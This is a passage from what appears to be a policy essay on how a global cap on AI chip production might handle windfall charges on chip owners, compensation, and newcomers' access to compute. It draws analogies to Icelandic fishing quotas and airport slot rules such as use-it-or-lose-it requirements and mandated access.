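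The obvious objection is that the condition no longer holds once the resource is scarce. A defender could answer that it held when the holders invested, and that people should not lose everything because others arrived later. This is a reasonable argument for letting an Icelandic crew keep fishing, or for letting a country close its coal plants gradually. It is a much weaker argument for letting holders sell the right to newcomers, who pay for it only because they are not allowed to start without it.

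Chip owners have a better claim to their chips than first users have to a common resource, because they paid the maker for them. That is a strong reason to let them keep the chips, but the price they paid did not include the value that the cap added later. The case for charging them is weaker than for charging Icelandic fishing companies that received a public resource for free. It is still fairly strong if the charge takes only part of the added value, falls on those who held the chips before anyone expected a cap, and comes with early notice.

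### Who should receive the money

Even if holders owe something, it is unclear whom they owe. Iceland's fees go to the treasury, and in 2025 the minister said the money would pay for infrastructure in rural areas. That may be a good use of it, but it doesn't directly help a fisherman who can't afford to lease a quota.

Latecomers would have the most direct claim under a chip cap. In the fourth year of the valuation example, a developer that rented 1,000 chips would pay $10.1 million more than without the cap. But it would be hard to identify who had lost out. Anyone could say they had been about to start an AI company, and a government that paid them all would face the run of claims that Iceland feared.

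Cash would also be a poor remedy. If governments used the money to help small developers rent chips, those developers would bid against one another for the same limited supply. Rents would rise, and much of the subsidy would go to the chip owners who had paid the charge. Giving latecomers a share of the new chips would help them more than cash would.

Paying the public is simpler, and makes sense if the whole public created the scarcity by supporting the cap. But a worldwide cap would affect people in many countries. If American companies own most of the chips and the US Treasury collects the charge, American taxpayers would receive the money while a developer in Nairobi paid the higher rent for chips.

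Countries with little compute could therefore ask for a share. They would be giving up the chance to build what the leading countries had already built, mainly to contain a risk that those countries had created. Bell and Parchomovsky support direct payments from winners to losers when the gain and the loss are closely linked. In their example, Detroit seized people's homes to give General Motors land for a factory. They think General Motors should have compensated the homeowners itself, which might also have made the company reconsider whether the factory was worth building.

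The comparison has limits. General Motors got the homeowners' land, whereas a chip owner might have opposed the cap and gained from it anyway. Bell and Parchomovsky base part of their argument on the responsibility of companies that use government power for their own benefit, and that part would apply only to owners that had lobbied for the cap. Each country's loss is also hard to measure. A country that would have bought few chips anyway has lost little money, though it may value the option it gave up. The treaty would have to settle the shares, because no court could order American companies to pay them.

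### Setting losses against gains

The same treaty could both help and harm a chip owner. MIRI's draft, for example, would make chips scarcer but ban the largest training runs, and it suggests that the United States could use the Takings Clause to pay owners whose small clusters had to move. Under Bell and Parchomovsky's approach, a government would subtract an owner's gains from any compensation and the owner's losses from any charge.

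American railroads applied only half of this rule in the nineteenth century. If a railroad took a strip of farmland worth $1,000 and the new line raised the value of the rest of the farm by $700, the railroad paid the farmer $300. A neighbor whose land also gained $700 but who lost nothing paid nothing, so only the farmer who lost land was charged for the benefit. A chip treaty would repeat this mistake if it reduced compensation for owners who had to move their chips but did not charge owners who could leave theirs in place.

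The table shows how the full rule would work for three invented companies.

| Company | Rise in the value of its chips ($ million) | Money spent and lost because of the treaty ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which rents chips to banks | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| B, which had begun a banned training run | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| C, which had built a site only for training | 50 | 200 | −150 |

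Without the set-off, B would owe as much as A even though it gained much less, and C would owe money on its chips despite being worse off overall. It is harder to say whether the government should pay C the $150 million. Bell and Parchomovsky's symmetry would favor payment if the lost site counted as a taking, while Kaplow would leave C with its loss and A with its gain.

Officials would have to avoid counting the same loss twice. If a ban on large training runs lowers what tenants will pay for a chip, the chip's market value already reflects the loss, so the owner could not fairly deduct it again. The set-off should cover only losses that the chip's price does not reflect, such as B's abandoned training run.

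Owners would probably also want to deduct the profits they had hoped to make. If governments allowed this, the fast-growing developer in the earlier example would owe nothing and could demand the $16.3 billion that the cap cost it overall. Every AI company would then have a reason to produce an optimistic forecast, and no official could prove it wrong. Past spending is a safer basis for the deduction because invoices document it.

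## Airport slots, use-it-or-lose-it rules and mandated access

A charge on windfalls would raise money, but it would not get newcomers any chips. New airlines have similar trouble getting slots at full airports. Since 1993, European law has tried to help them with a *use-it-or-lose-it rule*, which takes a scarce right away from a holder who leaves it idle. Airlines have given up very few slots at the busiest airports under this rule, and chip owners could evade a similar one more cheaply. Governments could instead try *mandated access*, which requires the holder of a scarce facility to let others use it on set terms.

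### How slots work

A slot is permission to use an airport's runway, terminal and gates to land or take off at a specific date and time. An independent coordinator gives airlines slots for free, in series of at least five for the same time and weekday during a summer or winter season.

The EU's *Council Regulation (EEC) No 95/93* (1993) lets an airline keep a series of slots for the next equivalent season if it operates at least 80% of them. An airline with a 9:15 departure on 30 Mondays must fly on at least 24 of them to keep the series. If it flies on fewer and has no accepted excuse, the whole series goes into a pool, along with any new capacity. The coordinator offers half of the pool to new entrants first. To qualify, an airline must usually hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day, counting the one it is requesting. An airline with more than 5% of the airport's slots can't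 qualify.

Accepted excuses for not using a slot include closed airspace and the grounding of a type of aircraft. The regulation rules out compensation if EU law later restricts or abolishes an airline's claim to its slots. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU.

### Few slots come back

The Department for Transport's *Airport slot reform* (2023) found that airlines held more than 99% of Heathrow's slots, and about 98% of Gatwick's, because they had held them before. Over the summer seasons from 2016 to 2022, Heathrow's pool supplied only 160 slots. Newcomers received 102 of them, so the preference for newcomers worked, but few slots were available. British Airways held about half of Heathrow's slots.

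International Airlines Group's *Slot Asset Values Exist Without Excess Airline Returns* (2026) reports finding no significant case in thirty years of an airline losing a Heathrow slot it wanted to keep. The group owns British Airways, and its argument that slots last indefinitely helped its case in a dispute over airport charges, but the tiny pool of slots available for reallocation supports its claim.

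A newcomer that can't get slots from the pool has to buy them, which Britain allows. In 2016 Oman Air reportedly paid Air France-KLM $75 million for one pair of Heathrow slots, enough for a daily return flight. Travel Weekly's *Oman Air pays record price for Heathrow slots* notes that neither airline confirmed the price, which Air Freight News calls the highest publicly reported. In 2025 Virgin Atlantic raised $745 million in loans secured on its Heathrow slots, so a right can evidently become valuable enough to borrow against even when a clause rules out compensation.

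International Airlines Group denies that these prices prove passengers pay too much. Heathrow's airlines earned an average operating margin of 9.7% in 2024, below the figure of about 10.5% that the group says they need to cover their cost of capital. It argues that a slot is valuable partly because the buyer can move it to another route, use it to feed long-haul flights or sell it later. These are good reasons not to value every slot at the airport at one sale price. But an airline that pays £40 million for a slot pair must expect some income that it could not earn at an airport with spare capacity.

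### Near-empty flights and waivers

When few people are flying, an airline may have to choose between running an empty flight and losing a slot worth millions. During the pandemic, newspapers called these "ghost flights". The Department for Transport counted flights that were less than 10% full, but its data don't show why airlines flew them. Some were carrying cargo or going to collect stranded travellers. The department estimates that its waivers may have prevented 300,000 ghost flights at Heathrow in two years. That figure assumes airlines would otherwise have flown every slot, which is unlikely because they were short of cash.

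Britain suspended the 80% rule from March 2020 to October 2021. The threshold was then 50% for one season and 70% for two more before returning to 80% in March 2023. A full waiver protects incumbents when newcomers might find it easiest to enter. The European Union tried to limit this effect in 2021 by making airlines return slots they did not plan to use, so that others could fly them. If the original holder failed to meet a reduced threshold of 50%, an airline that had flown at least five slots in the series could claim the series for the following year.

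Airlines sometimes make little use of a waiver. During the fuel crisis of summer 2026, the British government twice let them return up to 5% of their slots without losing their rights. ACL's *Utilisation of the UK Governments alleviation related to fuel Situation (NS26)* (2026) reports that airlines at Heathrow returned 1.29% the first time and 0.33% the second. They evidently wanted to use almost all of their slots, so the 80% rule was probably causing few unwanted flights that summer.

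### Whether newcomers gained

The most detailed evidence is in the European Commission's *Annexes 12-21 to the Impact Assessment* (2012). The table shows how many slots newcomers obtained through the rule, mostly between 2005 and 2010, and how many slots changed hands by any means between the summers of 2007 and 2010.

| Airport | Newcomers' share of pool slots | Newcomers' share of all slots | Slots that changed hands |
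|---|---|---|---|
| Heathrow | 48.4% | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| Gatwick | 18.2% | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Frankfurt | 25.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| Madrid | 12.0% | 1.6% | 19.5% |

At less crowded airports, many newcomers didn't claim the preference because they could get slots without it. But at Gatwick and Frankfurt, coordinators turned down many newcomers whose requested times were unavailable. Gatwick changed the most, mainly for reasons other than the preference. British Airways cut its flights there, easyJet acquired slots by buying the smaller airline GB Airways, and US airlines moved to Heathrow.

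Some newcomers did get slots. In 2006 the Brazilian airline TAM used the rule to start a daily flight between São Paulo and Heathrow in competition with British Airways, and the service was still running when the Commission reported. But TAM could get only an afternoon arrival slot, so its passengers had to leave Brazil around midnight.

At Paris Orly, easyJet was trying to challenge Air France but received only 14% of the pool slots allocated between 2002 and 2010, while airlines that later went bankrupt or lost their licences received 29%. The remaining airlines outside Air France's group each received enough slots for an average of 2.2 flights a day. These figures include slots that went to established airlines, so they are only a rough guide to the newcomer rule's effect.

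*Practices and Recommendations related to New Entrants* (2021), from the airports' trade association ACI EUROPE, cites a study by the consultancy Steer, which found that new entrants used their slots less than other airlines did and often gave them back after one or a few seasons. It also describes how an airline group can apply through a small subsidiary and transfer the slots to a larger one two years later. The economist David Starkie, whom the paper also cites, thought the preference for new entrants was unnecessary because low-cost airlines could buy slots or fly from smaller airports. Under a global cap on AI chip production, a latecomer to AI might have no alternative source of chips comparable to those smaller airports.

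Britain's CMA thinks historic rights have given incumbents entrenched positions at major airports. In its 2018 advice to the government, it argued that a few medium-sized challengers would help passengers more than many tiny ones. The 5% limit makes such challengers less likely to emerge, because an airline loses the preference just as it becomes a serious rival. The evidence shows that the rule barely affected the largest holders at Heathrow, but it can't show how much competition the rule created, because none of it compares similar airports with and without the rule.

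The British government proposed changes to airport slot allocation in 2023, including a power to redefine which airlines count as new entrants. Its consultation page, *Airport slot allocation system reform*, still listed no outcome in July 2026. The EU began its own review in August 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU wants feedback on airport-service rules* (2025).

### What an owner of idle chips could lose

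An airline that loses a slot keeps its aircraft, but a government that took away an idle chip would be taking the owner's property and might have to compensate them. A use-it-or-lose-it rule would be better applied to the right to buy replacement chips, if a cap created one. A company that left too many chips idle would keep them but lose some of its right to buy new ones. The penalty would be substantial, since the right to buy one chip at its ordinary price was worth $36,800 in the earlier example.

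Officials would also have to decide which excuses to accept. A power cut should count, and so should an order from treaty inspectors to switch chips off. High electricity prices probably should not. Similarly, during the 2026 fuel crisis, the European Commission said that a shortage of jet fuel could excuse an unused slot but a higher fuel price could not, according to Travel Extra's *Europe’s airports welcome Commission guidance on airport slot rules*.

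### What counts as using a chip

Officials can easily tell whether an aircraft took off, but they could measure a chip's use in more than one way. They could count the hours it spends working on any task, or divide the number of operations it performs by the most it could perform in the same time. An H100 running at its peak of 989 trillion operations a second would perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour.

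Chips often do far less useful work than their peak allows, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A chip that serves a chatbot must also be ready for busy periods, so it may do little at night. The table gives invented figures for three clusters.

| Cluster | Hours in use | Output while in use, as share of peak | Output over the whole year, as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
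| Training a model | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Serving a chatbot | 100% | 15% | 15% |
| Repeating a pointless calculation | 85% | 90% | 77% |

All three clusters would pass a test that required chips to be in use for 80% of hours. If officials instead required at least 50% of peak output, only the cluster running the pointless calculation would pass. Because nobody needs the result, its owner can choose a task that suits the chip perfectly.

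Such work would also be cheap. A chip in a large data center draws about one kilowatt, including cooling, so running it for 80% of the year takes about 7,000 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $560 a year. Over eight years the owner would spend about $4,500 to protect a right worth $36,800.

An owner with no strategic reason to leave a chip idle would not need the rule, because it could rent the chip out for $17,520 a year in the earlier example. An owner that does leave a chip idle has already decided that something else, such as weakening a rival or keeping capacity for next year, is worth more than the rent, so another $560 is unlikely to change its decision. Airlines have much more reason to avoid faking use, because a near-empty airliner needs a crew and a good deal of fuel.

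### What monitoring could detect

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review ways to check what chips are doing. A data center could record every job and the chip-hours it used, and inspectors could rerun a sample of them in a facility that both sides trusted. A secure processor attached to each chip could also save snapshots of its memory, which inspectors would compare with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think one version of this device could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. They are less hopeful about identifying jobs from outside signs such as power use, at least when a government is trying to hide something.

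These methods are meant to catch forbidden training, but they could also show that a chip was idle when its owner claimed it was busy. However, rerunning a job shows only that the chip did the declared work, which may have been worthless. Inspectors could reject crude tricks, such as repeating one calculation all night. They would have more trouble with an owner that trained hundreds of slightly different small models and called it research, because some real research looks much the same.

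A payment from an unrelated customer would be better evidence that a chip's work was useful. But if only paid work counted, a company such as Meta that uses its chips for its own products would fail the test even if all its chips were busy. Officials could instead require an owner to offer its spare chip-hours to outsiders, and penalise it for refusing a bid at the market rent. They would then only have to judge whether the owner had refused a reasonable offer. The owner could still claim to have no spare hours, so it would have to explain its own use whenever it rejected a bid.

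### When idle chips serve the cap's purpose

If governments adopted the cap to slow AI development, a rule that put idle chips to work could undermine it. Running 10,000 idle H100s 80% of the time would add about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations a year, at the chip speed Scher and colleagues at MIRI assume. That is enough for around 80 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A limit on large training runs would prevent some uses of this capacity, but developers could still run experiments that improve their methods.

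American regulators have faced this conflict at New York's airports. There are too few air traffic controllers to handle the normal number of flights, so the Federal Aviation Administration wants airlines to fly less. View from the Wing's *FAA Lets Airlines Keep New York Airport Slots Without Flying* reports that until October 2027 airlines can return up to 10% of their slots at JFK and LaGuardia without losing their rights to them. The blog complains that no other airline may use the returned slots, even temporarily. That is a fair complaint about competition, but letting newcomers use the slots would undo the reduction in flights.

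Governments could avoid the conflict by counting idle chips when they set the cap. If a use rule was likely to bring 10,000 idle chips back into use, they could allow 10,000 fewer new ones. Less capacity would sit unused, and total computing would stay about the same if the old and new chips were equally powerful. But if the estimate was too low, more chips would be in use than governments intended.

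Idle chips are also a risk, because a country that quit the agreement could switch them on at once. A government worried about this would do better to buy and destroy the chips than to make their owners use them.

### Reserving capacity for newcomers

Mandated access is easier to reconcile with a cap because it can change who uses a chip without increasing the number of chips in use. But it would give inspectors more developers to monitor.

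If every company with more than 100,000 chips had to reserve 5% of its capacity for newcomers, a company with one million would reserve 50,000. If officials divided these equally among 1,000 startups, each would get 50 chips. That might be plenty to adapt an existing model, but at MIRI's assumed speed, a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take 50 H100s almost two years. If five developers got 10,000 chips each, each could finish the same run in three or four days. Orly's small allocations suggest that spreading capacity widely is a poor way to create strong competitors, though it would suit universities and companies that only want to run models.

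The quality of the reserved chips matters too. TAM got into Heathrow but had to accept inconvenient flight times. A cloud company might likewise offer its oldest chips, spread across several buildings, on a day's notice. An access rule would therefore need to specify the size of the clusters, the speed of the connections within them and how long a tenant could stay.

Officials should reduce access to reserved chips gradually as a developer's own holdings grow, rather than set a sharp limit like the one for airlines. Suppose a developer could rent 5,000 reserved chips only while it owned fewer than 2,000. A developer that owned 1,999 would have 6,999 in total, and buying one more would cut this to 2,000. If the allowance were instead 5,000 chips minus half the number the developer owned, a developer with 2,000 could rent 4,000, and one with 10,000 could rent none. A developer's total would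 then rise with every chip it bought.

Officials would have to count chips on long leases as well, and treat related companies as one. The EU's temporary pandemic rules counted an airline's slots together with those of its parent and sister companies. Officials would also have to decide whether a startup partly owned by Amazon or Google qualified as a newcomer.

### Cost or market price

A cost-based price would cover the owner's running costs and a normal return on the purchase price. In the earlier example, a chip cost $30,000 to buy and $5,000 a year to run, and was rented for 7,008 hours a year. Over eight years, at a 10% return, that price would be about $1.50 an hour. If officials assumed a five-year life, it would be $1.84, so setting the price would reopen the argument over useful life.

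Under the cap, the market rent is $2.50 per chip-hour. A newcomer that rents 1,000 chips at $1.50 per chip-hour pays $10.5 million a year for chip time worth $17.5 million at the market rent. The scarcity rent of $7 million a year moves from the owner to the tenant. Suppose the tenant's own project would bring in $2.00 per chip-hour. The table shows what each side gets.

| Terms | Owner receives ($ million) | Tenant's profit if it uses the chips ($ million) | Tenant's profit if it resells the time ($ million) |
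|---|---|---|---|
| Cost price, resale allowed | 10.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Cost price, resale banned | 10.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Market price | 17.5 | −3.5 | 0 |

A tenant that may resell the chips makes twice as much by doing so as by building anything with them. People would start AI companies just to qualify for access. A ban on resale stops this, but then the chips go to a project worth $2.00 an hour when someone else would pay $2.50. The tenant might also evade the ban by selling itself to a company that wants its chips.

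Airport rules delay resale without preventing it. A newcomer generally can't transfer its slots to another airline for two equivalent seasons, and in 2023 the British government proposed extending the restriction to four seasons and applying it to incumbents' new slots as well. Once the restriction ends, an airline can sell its free slots for millions. For chips, officials could make the access right non-transferable and end it when the company stopped using the capacity or was bought by a larger company.

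Cost pricing also gives the owner a reason to serve these renters poorly. The company that reserved 50,000 chips would earn about $350 million a year less than if it rented them at the market rate, and it might respond with slow repairs and poor support. Far more newcomers would want chips at $1.50 than at $2.50, so officials would have to choose among them by lottery, by waiting list or by judging their projects.

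Charging a market price avoids most of these difficulties. Officials could auction the reserved capacity among qualified newcomers, let the owner keep $1.50 an hour and put the rest into a public fund. The public would receive the scarcity rent, and tenants would have little to gain from reselling. An auction would not help a startup that couldn't afford the market price, but it would help one that could pay and still faced a refusal, a long wait or a demand for a three-year contract.

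If governments also wanted to help poorer developers, they could offer them a discount that shrank over two or three years. This would give the developers time to find customers without letting them count on cheap chips indefinitely.

### Who checks security

An owner could have good reasons to turn a tenant away. The tenant might be a front for a sanctioned company, or careless enough to let thieves steal a dangerous model. But an owner that competes with the tenant could also invent such reasons, so someone else should decide.

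Airport slot coordination is a reasonable model for regulating access to chips. Governments must keep the slot coordinator separate from any single interested party and fund it in a way that protects its independence. When the coordinator refuses a request, it must give reasons and identify the nearest available alternative. An access regulator could do the same for chips, with a short deadline so that an owner couldn't shut out a startup by stalling.

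The tenant also needs protection, because it would be running its most valuable software on a rival's machines. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on Nvidia chips that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. They discuss using these areas to test AI models, but a tenant could use them too. They warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government. Inspectors would also need enough access to confirm that the tenant was not doing banned training, and the tenant would have to trust them with what they saw.

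*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities managed shared fisheries and irrigation systems over generations. The arrangements that lasted tended to set clear limits on who could use the resource, let users help change the rules, and punish offences in proportion to their seriousness. Under an access scheme, a tenant that sublet a few chips might lose part of its allowance at first, and all of it only if it did so again. However, the communities Ostrom studied ran their own resources, while the owners of reserved chips would be forced to take part.

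### Publicly funded computing

Governments can also give newcomers access to publicly funded chips. Garrido-Merchán cites the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States and the EU's supercomputing initiative, EuroHPC, which both pool computing capacity for broad use. BigScience, a research collaboration, used publicly granted supercomputer time to produce openly licensed large language models, but a company that serves millions of customers every day would need far more capacity.

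A public pool of chips avoids disputes over how much to pay a private owner. If the government bought the chips before anyone expected a cap, it would be an incumbent holder and could pass the benefit on to newcomers. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips would cost $300 million before the cap and $668 million after it. The government would still have to decide who got the chips and at what price, and a free or cheap allocation would need the same resale limits as a private one.

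India subsidises access to GPUs, which can help more developers as long as suppliers can add chips. Under a binding cap, much of the subsidy would go to chip owners through higher rents, unless India bought chips before the cap began or secured a reserved share of new production. If it did either, the subsidy would determine who used those chips.
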